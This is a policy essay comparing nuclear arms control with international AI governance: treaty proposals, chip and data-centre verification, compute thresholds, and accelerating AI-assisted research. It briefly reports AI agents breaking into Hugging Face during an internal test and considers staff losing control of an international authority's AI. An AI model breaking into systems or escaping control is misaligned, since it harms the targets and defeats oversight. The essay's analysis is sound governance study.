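Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence in 2023, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has also cited the agency as a model. Such a body could set safety standards, carry out research and inspect laboratories. Its supporters usually say less about the treaty behind the IAEA's inspections. Before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, the IAEA could mostly inspect only what governments had chosen to submit, often as a condition of buying a reactor. An AI agency without a similar treaty would likewise have no right to enter a laboratory if the host government objected.

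Many of the works that Hatz surveys therefore suggest several overlapping institutions instead of one, drawing on the bodies that set rules for civil aviation, assess climate science and run shared physics laboratories. Separate bodies would be easier to set up, because a government that refused inspections might still join in research. However, that government could then benefit from the research without accepting inspections.

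Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", proposes that member countries share AI's benefits and restrict chip exports to non-members. The terms would suit many smaller countries, which can't make advanced chips and would get access to something valuable in exchange for regulating their developers. China would gain little by joining, because it already has its own chip industry and models only months behind the best American ones. The restrictions would also give it another reason to make its own chips. The plan could plausibly hold America's allies together, but China might well stay out.

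Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+", named after the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A limited number of states would have advanced AI, accept rules on how to use it and share the benefits with other states. Hatz sees its appeal as requiring less intrusive monitoring than a full ban. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement could divide the world into haves and have-nots, a long-standing complaint about the nuclear treaty.

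The club would also be hard to define. The nuclear treaty could use a cut-off date because a test explosion is a public event that clearly shows which countries qualify. Nobody can draw such a clear line for AI. A treaty could define advanced AI by the compute used to train it, but better methods keep reducing the compute developers need, so countries outside the club would soon be able to build what the treaty had reserved for members. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit and negotiate each change.

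Emery-Xu and colleagues have also revived the Acheson–Lilienthal Report's idea of international control. For AI, this might mean an authority that owned the largest data centres and did the most dangerous research itself. If anyone else trained a very large model, that would be as clear a warning sign as running an unlicensed uranium plant.

But two parts of the 1946 design suit AI poorly. A government that seized one of the Atomic Development Authority's nuclear plants would still have needed months to make a bomb, whereas one that seized a data centre might get a finished AI system the same day. An international AI authority would also possess the most capable AI in the world. If its staff lost control of that system, or if one country gained control of the staff, international ownership would have created the danger it was supposed to prevent. People could also have misused the Atomic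 Development Authority, but it would not have owned anything that could act on its own.

### The case against a non-proliferation model

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons not to copy the nuclear treaty. The first is that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so most countries can do without nuclear technology, while AI is useful in almost every business. AI might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, but so might a physics doctorate, and governments do not control doctorates as they control weapons.

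The second reason is that AI's ingredients are hard to deny to anyone. The essay calls the nuclear regime "essentially an export cartel", which works because a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium and few countries can supply them. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips, but smugglers have moved large numbers to China, and export controls encourage Chinese companies to make their own. Developers can also make up for weaker chips with better algorithms. On this view, export controls delay the spread of advanced AI, and governments still have to decide what to do with the extra time.

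The third is that AI gives an advantage by degrees. Even a crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, so it makes sense to focus on stopping the first one. A slightly better AI model makes its owner only slightly stronger, so there is no equivalent first model to stop. The essay concedes that superintelligence might be different if whoever built it first gained a lasting lead, but calls the concept ambiguous and unproven.

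Supporters of chip controls reply that advanced chips are the best chokepoint available. The American company Nvidia dominates their design, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them and depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Girish Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz reviews, argue that this lets governments control chips in a way they could never control data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. They accept that the comparison with uranium is limited. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and once somebody publishes a model's weights, controls on training come too late for that model.

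The two sides partly have different goals in mind. If governments wanted to keep useful AI away from most of the world, the essay's objections would be close to decisive. Limiting only the few largest training runs is more realistic, because each run needs a great many chips at one site or a few linked sites, and smuggling in several thousand may not be enough. The chokepoint works for that purpose as long as the most dangerous systems need the most compute and China can't make enough chips of its own, but neither condition is likely to last indefinitely.

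Zaidi and Dafoe raise a related problem that chip controls do not solve. Once a country has a secure second-strike force, more nuclear weapons add little, which made it easier for the superpowers to accept limits. Zaidi and Dafoe see no similar plateau for AI, and a government that expects every improvement to be worth having will find it harder to agree to stop developing it.

As an alternative, the essay recommends national and international standards bodies, such as the American Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Such bodies suit AI products well, but they would have done less about the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI was still testing those agents internally. Regulation that starts only when a company sells a product may come after the most dangerous stage.

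### What governments have agreed

The American government has so far chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI of all kinds. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that at the event the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the Accord legal force.

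The Accord had no deadlines until the White House published some on 3 December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

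The auditors have no deadline, and each company hires its own. Baruch would have called such audits "pious thoughts" because they come without penalties. Still, audits within one country could be a useful start. IAEA inspectors rely heavily on governments' accounts of their own nuclear material, and an international AI inspectorate would need similar national records to check.

There is even less to enforce between the United States and China. Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September and called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump resisted new limits, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Reports differ on how much the two leaders settled. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* says they agreed to create the channel, whereas Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reports only that they would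 continue a dialogue and discuss how to notify each other of incidents. The American trade representative said the meeting had produced "no specific new AI developments".

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some joint guardrails but gave no details. The next day the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included that agreement. China's published account included only the broader principle that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Udinmwen, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), notes that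 neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

According to the White House's written account of their meeting in Peru in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed the narrower principle that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more, since armies already use AI to choose targets and fly drones. "Involved" could also mean anything from approving each strike to switching the system on, and without a text, either government can choose the meaning that suits it. By contrast, Baruch and Gromyko produced written plans within a week of each other in 1946, so everyone could see where they disagreed.

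## Verification: what inspectors can see and count

Even a precise written agreement on AI would be of little use to Washington or Beijing unless each could tell whether the other was keeping it. The same problem held up a ban on all nuclear tests in early 1963. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year while Washington wanted seven. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspections were needed, but inspectors could also spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, so the Limited Test Ban Treaty did not cover underground tests.

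Anyone who designs a system of verification has to answer three questions:

- What must inspectors observe to know whether a country is complying?
- What else does the country reveal by letting them observe it?
- Will they discover cheating early enough for anyone to act?

Inspectors who can go anywhere without notice will catch more cheats, but they will also see more secrets. Technical experts can't settle how much doubt is acceptable. Opponents of a full test ban pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible, but judging whether anyone could do it unnoticed required guesses about geology and engineering. The choice between three inspections and seven was a political judgement about how much risk to accept.

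### Accounting for uranium and plutonium

Nuclear inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium and spend little time looking for bombs, because producing the material is harder to hide than assembling a weapon. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point out that a country can assemble a bomb in a small laboratory, whereas making the explosive material takes large plants or produces emissions that outsiders can detect.

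*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors account for nuclear material. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons report how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and the IAEA checks these reports. The agency aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", its estimate of what a country needs for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors typically return every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, so that they would discover a loss before the country could finish a weapon. Critics consider both standards too lax, arguing that a bomb might need only an eighth to a half as much material and that modern plants enrich uranium faster than the agency's timetable assumes.

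Most of the methods are simple. Inspectors count containers, tip them to judge their weight, hold radiation detectors against them and send samples to a laboratory. They put seals on stored material and leave cameras running so they don't have to measure everything again on the next visit.

A government that wanted to steal from its own stock could empty a few containers or take a little from many. Inspectors measure many containers roughly to detect emptied ones, and measure a random sample precisely to detect small removals. If a government has tampered with 5 per cent of a large stock, the chance that *n* randomly chosen containers are all untouched is 0.95^*n*, which is about 10 per cent when *n* is 45. Forty-five precise measurements therefore give a 90 per cent chance of detecting the tampering, which is the agency's minimum standard for the most sensitive material. A stock of 10,000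 containers needs barely more measurements than a stock of 1,000, which helps keep inspection affordable. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) puts the agency's work at about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities. According to Baker, the agency's verification budget in 2022 was roughly $150 million.

Inspected countries keep some control over what they reveal. Their officials may escort the inspectors, and the agency has elaborate rules against disclosure. In 1998 it reported that it knew of no substantiated leak of the information it had collected since 1970.

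### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

As far as anyone knows, no country has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under these full inspections. Countries that wanted a bomb built secret plants instead. Iraq ran part of its weapons programme in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities that inspectors did not find during routine inspections.

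The inspectors' agreements covered only the sites that governments declared, so the inspectors had not been careless. Baker writes that the negotiators had accepted this gap because they expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, thought most countries incapable of building a complete set, and knew that governments would not let inspectors roam freely. After the discovery of Iraq's programme in 1991, the agency negotiated a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit almost any location and wipe surfaces to collect particles of nuclear material. In Iran they found unexplained uranium particles at three undeclared sites. But the protocol binds only countries that accept it, and the agency still relies mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look.

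Soon after inspections began in North Korea in the early 1990s, inspectors found that the country had processed more plutonium than it admitted. Governments had this evidence of cheating more than a decade before North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, but years of diplomacy failed to prevent the test.

### Listening for tests and counting warheads

The International Monitoring System, a network of about 300 sensor stations, detects nuclear tests from a distance. Its instruments pick up vibrations in the ground and sound waves in the sea and air, and they sample the air for radioactive particles. The system detected all six of North Korea's known tests. It reveals little else about a country, since most of the evidence crosses borders by itself. But it gives no warning before a test, and by the time it detects one, the country already has a working device.

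Verifying limits on missiles required closer access. The first American and Soviet agreements to limit them, in 1972, relied on satellites and other remote methods because Moscow rejected inspectors for fear of espionage. Moscow accepted inspectors in the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned land-based missiles of intermediate range. In *Nuclear Arms Control and Verification*, Glaser (2024) counts about 850 on-site inspections of five types under the treaty.

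The Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missiles but could keep the longer-range SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, write that the two looked identical from outside, but inspectors could tell them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. American monitors also lived near the factory at Votkinsk that still produced the SS-25. They watched its exits without going inside and had an industrial X-ray machine to check what came out. The Soviet Union could thus keep its methods for building the SS-25 secret while proving that it was not shipping SS-20s.

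New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, let inspectors count the warheads on a missile directly. The hosts opened the missile's front end but put a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could see how many there were without learning their design. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026, as Fujimoto and Benz note. The method had worked well, but it depended on both governments being willing to use it.

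Governments took decades to accept all this. Twenty-four years passed between the argument over whether to allow three or seven inspections and the INF Treaty. At first the IAEA inspected only research reactors, and its members would have regarded unannounced visits as an intolerable breach of sovereignty. Baker points out that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of a weaker one.

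### Baker's case for optimism

Baker studied this history to find out how hard an AI treaty would be to verify. He concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those governments have already managed in nuclear arms control. His claim covers only the training of AI systems on thousands of specialised chips. He assumes the chips would have built-in features that help inspectors, such as a log that shows if anyone has tampered with it.

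He considers three obstacles. The first is secrecy, since companies and armies may not want to say where their data centres are. But the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were, which was surely more sensitive. The second is cost. His rough estimate is that inspecting AI chips would cost about as much as the IAEA's nuclear inspections, or less. The third is that AI inspectors would have no precedents or legal powers. He suggests starting with a limited system that governments can quickly strengthen, as they strengthened the nuclear one after Iraq.

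The weak point is the preparation, because someone must first invent an affordable way to check what a chip has done without exposing its owner's secrets or letting the owner cheat. Baker acknowledges this. Two years later, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) found plausible approaches to every technical problem they identified, but expected that a determined government could probably get round the hardware checks until researchers had made substantial progress.

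Daley objects instead that in AI each of the familiar difficulties makes the others worse. A government that fears espionage will restrict what inspectors see. This leaves doubt about whether it is complying, so opponents of the treaty in the other country demand more access, which increases the fear of espionage. Better AI makes the problem harder, because a rival could store apparently harmless records of chip use and later analyse them with stronger systems to work out a laboratory's research schedule. Daley is probably right that this would make an agreement harder to reach, but the 1963 negotiations had much the same difficulty, and the two governments eventually overcame it for missiles.

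### Tracing the chips

An AI inspectorate would probably begin with the chips, since TSMC makes nearly all the advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that only three companies make the high-speed memory these chips need. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today, since nobody could secretly build a factory that could make frontier AI chips.

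Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, of which it could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace most of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so the missing million, though only 5 per cent of the total, could be enough for about ten projects of the largest size.

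The missing chips are unlikely to all be in one place, and many probably belong to small companies with nothing to hide. But smugglers leave no reliable sales records, and a government that expected a treaty might stockpile chips before signing it. Barnett wants new chips to report their location and to stop working if they can't, but this wouldn't affect the millions already in use.

### Finding data centres

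Satellites can find the largest data centres without anyone's permission. Researchers often measure computing power in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Ten thousand of these chips draw about 10 megawatts and fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Nearly all that electricity turns into heat, so the building needs cooling towers or large chillers that would be unusual on any other building of its size. Joshua Clymer tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre in his sample above 10 megawatts and none of the smaller ones.

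The smaller a data centre is, the more it looks like an ordinary building. A thousand H100s need the kind of cooling equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets, and a hundred fit in a 12-metre container. Electricity records can also fail to distinguish data centres from other customers. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, but so do aluminium smelters and bitcoin mines, and millions of ordinary commercial customers each use as much power as a hundred H100s.

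Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most sites with at least 10,000 H100s if nobody were hiding them. They acknowledge that the figure comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. They could not rule out that a government could hide a site with 100,000 H100s, though doing so would be difficult. Developers might also split a training run among many small sites connected by the internet, and they are getting better at this.

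Finding a site also doesn't reveal what it is used for, because the same chips can run a chatbot and, a few hours later, train a banned model. Outsiders trying to enforce mutual assured AI malfunction would face this problem.

### Checking what the chips did

Inspectors would therefore need records. The owner of each large data centre would declare which models it had trained or run there, and inspectors would check that the declarations were true and complete. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to do this:

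- **Features inside the chip.** The chip keeps a protected record of its own work. This could be the most precise method, but it requires trust in whoever designed and made the chip.
- **Network taps.** Devices that both sides have examined record the data passing between chips, and inspectors compare it with the declared work. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centres.
- **Reruns and power meters.** Inspectors repeat randomly chosen parts of a declared training run on a computer that both sides trust and see whether they get the same result. Meters show how much work the chips did in total.
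- **People.** Inspectors interview staff and protect whistleblowers, while intelligence agencies make their own enquiries. Governments could start on this soon, but its success depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are.

Rerunning declared jobs and metering power, used together, come closest to the IAEA's accounting of nuclear material. If the meters show that a data centre did 100 units of work in a month and the declared jobs account for only 80, the operator has to explain the other 20. But an operator could try to hide undeclared work by inflating the declared jobs, and power readings are too imprecise to reveal small violations.

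Owners would also have to protect the model weights and training methods that inspectors want to test, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. One answer is "confidential computing", which serves roughly the same purpose as the soft cover over New START's warheads. The owner and the inspectors each put encrypted information into a secure chip. The chip runs a test that both have approved and releases only the result, such as whether the model passed. The British government's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions.

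*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record a data centre's traffic in a form that neither side could secretly alter. The design does not address hidden data centres, and Koopmanschap and Barten find a similar imbalance in the eight proposals they compared, which cover watching known chips in more detail than finding unknown ones. A government that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to get it caught, so better records at declared sites do little to deter one that can hide a site elsewhere, as Iraq showed.

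Inspectors would need the records while training was still under way. An IAEA inspector who discovers that plutonium is missing may have weeks or months before it is made into a bomb. Discovering a banned training run after it has finished gives the other side what Daley calls "information, not a warning", because the developer already has the model and may have copied it.

### Watching finished models

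Training takes thousands of chips, but a finished model can run on a few. A treaty restricting how people used dangerous models would therefore have to cover small computer rooms as well as huge data centres, so Barnett thinks it would take far fewer resources to prevent anyone from training such a model than to control it afterwards. Most of the methods Baker and colleagues describe cover only uses of AI that need thousands of chips for months.

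Limits on training also fail to cover much of what people worry about. Some models solve harder problems when given more time, so a developer can get new abilities from a model without any further training. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test, and a perfect record of how OpenAI had trained them would not have shown inspectors that an attack was in progress.

A model that a developer keeps to itself would be harder still to monitor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests using spies, leaks, whistleblowers and hacking to learn how capable a secret system is. Governments already use these methods against one another, but a treaty cannot guarantee them.

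### A limit that has to keep falling

Many proposals would ban or license training above a certain number of arithmetic operations. The strict limits that Koopmanschap and Barten found range from 10^24 to 10^27. Such a limit goes out of date as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a limit of 10^26 operations must fall after *t* years to:

10^26 / *g*^*t*

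Nobody knows *g* precisely. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models that reached the same ability at different times and finds falls of twofold to four-hundredfold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but it describes this method as "quite unreliable".

The table's last column shows how many H100s could complete a run of the permitted size in 100 days if each does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

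| Yearly fall in compute needed | Limit after three years | H100s needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 |
| Tenfold | 10^23 | 29 |
| Sixtyfold | 4.6 × 10^20 | Less than one |

At the start, a prohibited run would need a data centre that satellites could probably find. Even at the slowest of these rates, it would need fewer than 10,000 H100s after one year, and after three years it could use a site that looks much like a supermarket from above. At tenfold a year, the chips would fit in a small room. A developer willing to wait longer than 100 days could use even fewer chips.

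The fall might slow under a treaty. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the improvement between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. One was a new model design, the transformer, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If developers could no longer train larger models, they might gain less from such discoveries.

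Barnett (2025) is less hopeful in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 improvements used in two leading models and estimated how much compute their inventors had needed. Even a limit of eight H100s would have allowed about half of them. The two findings are compatible, because Barnett counted improvements without weighing how much each one helped. Researchers with a few chips could keep finding many useful improvements but miss some of the most valuable ones. A limit on compute would therefore probably slow the fall but not stop it.

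Governments could also try to restrict the research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check whether a country is complying. Few people can advance frontier research, so others might notice if they all stopped publishing, as Flyorov noticed in 1942 that American physicists had. This sign will become less useful as AI systems do more of the research.

Baker and colleagues conclude that no fixed limit on compute is likely to hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems while people prepare defences against what those systems can do.

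### Uranium and compute

The significant quantity of uranium barely changes, because it depends on physics. Engineers can design a bomb that needs less uranium, but they can't reduce the requirement tenfold every year. Nuclear inspectors can therefore keep using much the same scales and detectors for decades, whereas AI inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller quantities of compute.

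Uranium and plutonium also leave radioactive particles behind, sometimes long after a cleanup. Chips aren't radioactive, so if a developer had erased the records of a banned training run, inspectors couldn't detect it by swabbing the machines.

Stolen uranium shows up as missing material in the accounts, but a chip can be used for prohibited work without being moved. AI inspectors would therefore have to track what each chip was doing as well as where it was. They would also find it harder to tell permitted work from prohibited work. Fuel for most power stations contains less than 5 per cent uranium-235, and bomb material usually contains about 90 per cent, so an instrument can tell them apart. No instrument can separate AI's peaceful uses from its dangerous ones in this way. Daley compares the difficulty to the one posed by biological weapons, since a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or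 a deadly germ.

Besides having few suppliers, chips have a short useful life, which also helps inspectors. Hidden chips wear out and fall behind newer ones, while hidden plutonium stays usable for thousands of years. However, the compute needed to train a dangerous model is falling, which partly cancels this advantage, because chips too weak to train one today may be good enough in a few years.

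Baker's argument is therefore strongest for large training runs at declared sites, where inspectors could adapt much of what nuclear inspectors do. Inspecting these sites would be worthwhile, since the largest developers currently work at them. The argument is much weaker for hidden chips, and weaker still for models that already exist.

After South Africa gave up its six nuclear bombs, inspectors used the old production records of its enrichment plant to check whether the uranium it declared matched the amount the plant could have made. Inspectors cannot do a similar calculation for a finished AI model. Barnett notes that the weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and that ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. A developer could show inspectors that it had erased a model from every computer in the building,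 but they could not tell whether someone had already carried a copy out.

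## Speed of change and the time left to respond

Most of the proposed ways to inspect AI need years of further work, and nobody knows whether governments have that long. Russell worried about a similar lag in *Has Man a Future?*, complaining that "habits of thought cannot change as quickly as techniques". He traced the lag to early humans, who survived by being suspicious and fierce towards wild animals and turned the same instincts on rival groups as that danger faded. In his account, those instincts had barely changed since then, even though weapons had improved vastly.

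How dangerous such a lag is depends on how long it lasts and how much the technology changes in the meantime.

### How long governments took over the bomb

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Discovery of fission to the first nuclear test (1938–1945) | Under 7 years |
| Hiroshima to the first Soviet bomb (1949) | 4 years |
| Hiroshima to the Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | 18 years |
| Hiroshima to the signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 23 years |
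| Hiroshima to the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles (1987) | 42 years |

Nuclear weapons at first advanced much faster than diplomacy. Between Hiroshima in 1945 and the Bravo test in 1954, the power of the largest bomb rose about a thousandfold, an average of one doubling roughly every ten months. Contrasting fast AI with slow nuclear weapons therefore gets the early history wrong.

But the growth in explosive power did not last. Much bigger bombs offered little advantage, and nobody has tested one larger than the 50-megaton bomb the Soviet Union exploded in 1961. Missiles kept getting more accurate, but the governments that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty were dealing with a bomb that physicists had understood for well over a decade. AI has not levelled off in this way so far.

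### Measuring the pace of AI

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, including architectural drawings, graphic design and animation. Human reviewers compare each result with a professional's work, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well. When the index began in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. By July 2026 the record was 16.1 per cent, according to DoNews' *Claude Fable 5 Sets Remote Labour Automation Record of 16.1%* (2026), a Chinese news item the site labels as machine-written. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

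This is a large rise for thirteen months, but it doesn't mean that AI can do 41 per cent of remote work. The index covers eight kinds of project, each with a clear brief and a finished product. It leaves out most of the work around a project, such as finding out what a client wants or keeping the project going for months. A client who gave every project to the best agent would still get inferior work more than half the time.

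Results on everyday office work are weaker. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, even though two of them ranked highest on its capability index.

Another rough measure is how often companies release models. Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 between July and November 2026, and OpenAI launched three models in September. The amount of progress in each release varies, since companies choose when to release a model and what to call it, and they keep some models private. The count is more useful for estimating how quickly a safety assessment goes out of date. If a regulator took a year to examine a model, its developer would have replaced it several times by the time the report came out.

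METR times people on software tasks and measures how long a task a model can finish about half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that this length rose for Anthropic's models from four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that. The general trend is now a doubling about every four months, down from every seven. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before.

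### How well AI chooses experiments

The most relevant test for judging how much time is left is probably *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measures skill at research. It gave 20 models eight open-ended problems of the kind AI developers work on, such as choosing training data. Each model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI system wrote all the code, so the result didn't depend on the model's own programming skill. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, and the best human attempt at each problem set the standard. A model that matched the best human result in half the computing time scored 2.

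Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a margin of error from about 1.2 to 4.4. Each attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human. The best score has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The quality of the models' final results, judged without regard to computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. Models are quickly getting better at reaching an expert's result with less compute, but they are surpassing it much more slowly.

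The problems were also tidier than real research, because each came with a reliable way to score progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by about half, though with so few problems this could be chance. They also had another model classify 540 of the final entries, and it found none with a genuinely new component. The human experts' entries had none either, so a 40-hour contest may be a poor place to look for invention.

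TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can tell which problems are worth working on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied this by asking models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The paper estimates that the researchers agreed with one another 77 per cent of the time.

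### When AI helps to build AI

AI systems now do a good deal of the work of building their successors, so each improvement in AI can make the next one come sooner. For the time left to respond, this is the most important difference from nuclear weapons. No bomb has ever helped to design a better one, and although a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, physicists had to work out the design.

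By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic admits that the eightfold figure overstates the gain in productivity, since it is based on lines of code and ignores their quality. In a poll of 130 of its research staff, the median guess was that AI let them produce four times as much, which Anthropic also thinks is somewhat high.

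METR, an outside organisation, arrived at a lower figure for progress itself after investigating inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, using internal data and interviews. According to Globaia's summary, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, but found that AI was mainly helping researchers and could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

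Eight times the code can yield twice the progress because of a rule that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *k* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *k*)

When AI does 80 per cent of a job ten times faster, the whole job goes only 3.6 times faster. Even if that 80 per cent took no time, the job would go only five times faster, because people would still be doing the other fifth at their old speed. Anthropic has already run into this, since its engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

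The limit disappears if AI can do the remaining fifth too, which is why so much depends on research judgement. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the suggestion of the best model of April 2026 to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. But on a second set of moments, where the researchers had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

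### From years to months

Suppose developers take 12 months to build the next generation of AI, and each generation helps them build the one after it in 70 per cent of the time. The sixth generation then takes two months, and all six arrive within three years. If each generation instead takes 10 per cent longer than the last because the easy ideas have been used up, the sixth takes 19 months and all six take nearly eight years. Governments could follow the slower process but probably not the faster one, and a small difference in the strength of the feedback separates the two.

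Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when the process would keep speeding up without any extra people or chips. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which is how little compute developers need to reach a given level of ability. A gain in efficiency affects later research directly, usually by making further gains harder to find, and indirectly, by producing a more capable AI that helps with the research. The condition is:

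*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

A 1 per cent rise in efficiency directly changes the yearly amount of new improvement by *a* per cent. It also makes AI *c* per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent of added capability raises the yearly improvement by *b* per cent, so the indirect effect is *b* × *c*. In ordinary industries *a* is well below 1. If *a* were 0.4 for AI, a figure chosen only for illustration, the indirect effect would have to exceed 0.6.

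From the available data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on Epoch AI's index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. They put the actual figure at about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, and think it has been rising. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it leaves out gains from choosing experiments better. Jaffe and Sherburn add those gains and find that the condition could hold over most of the plausible range if AI runs the laboratory entirely. If a third of the research budget still goes to human researchers, the condition holds in only about half of that range, and in none of it if experiments take more than about 30 per cent of the budget.

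AI can also speed up without meeting this condition, because companies keep adding chips and staff. If research became ten times faster, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine, developers would make as much progress in five months as they now make in four years, the time between Hiroshima and the first Soviet nuclear test. Parliaments and treaty negotiations would still move at their current pace.

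### Reasons to expect more time

The most serious objection is that research needs chips as well as ideas. Testing an idea at full scale can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, so even a laboratory with a million brilliant AI researchers would have to wait for them. Cunningham and colleagues note that improvements in algorithms have historically depended on growing compute, and that shortages of electricity or capital may slow this growth. Better judgement about experiments partly makes up for a lack of chips, since it has much the same effect as owning more. But TasteVal measured that effect on a single chip, and nobody knows whether it is as large in a data centre.

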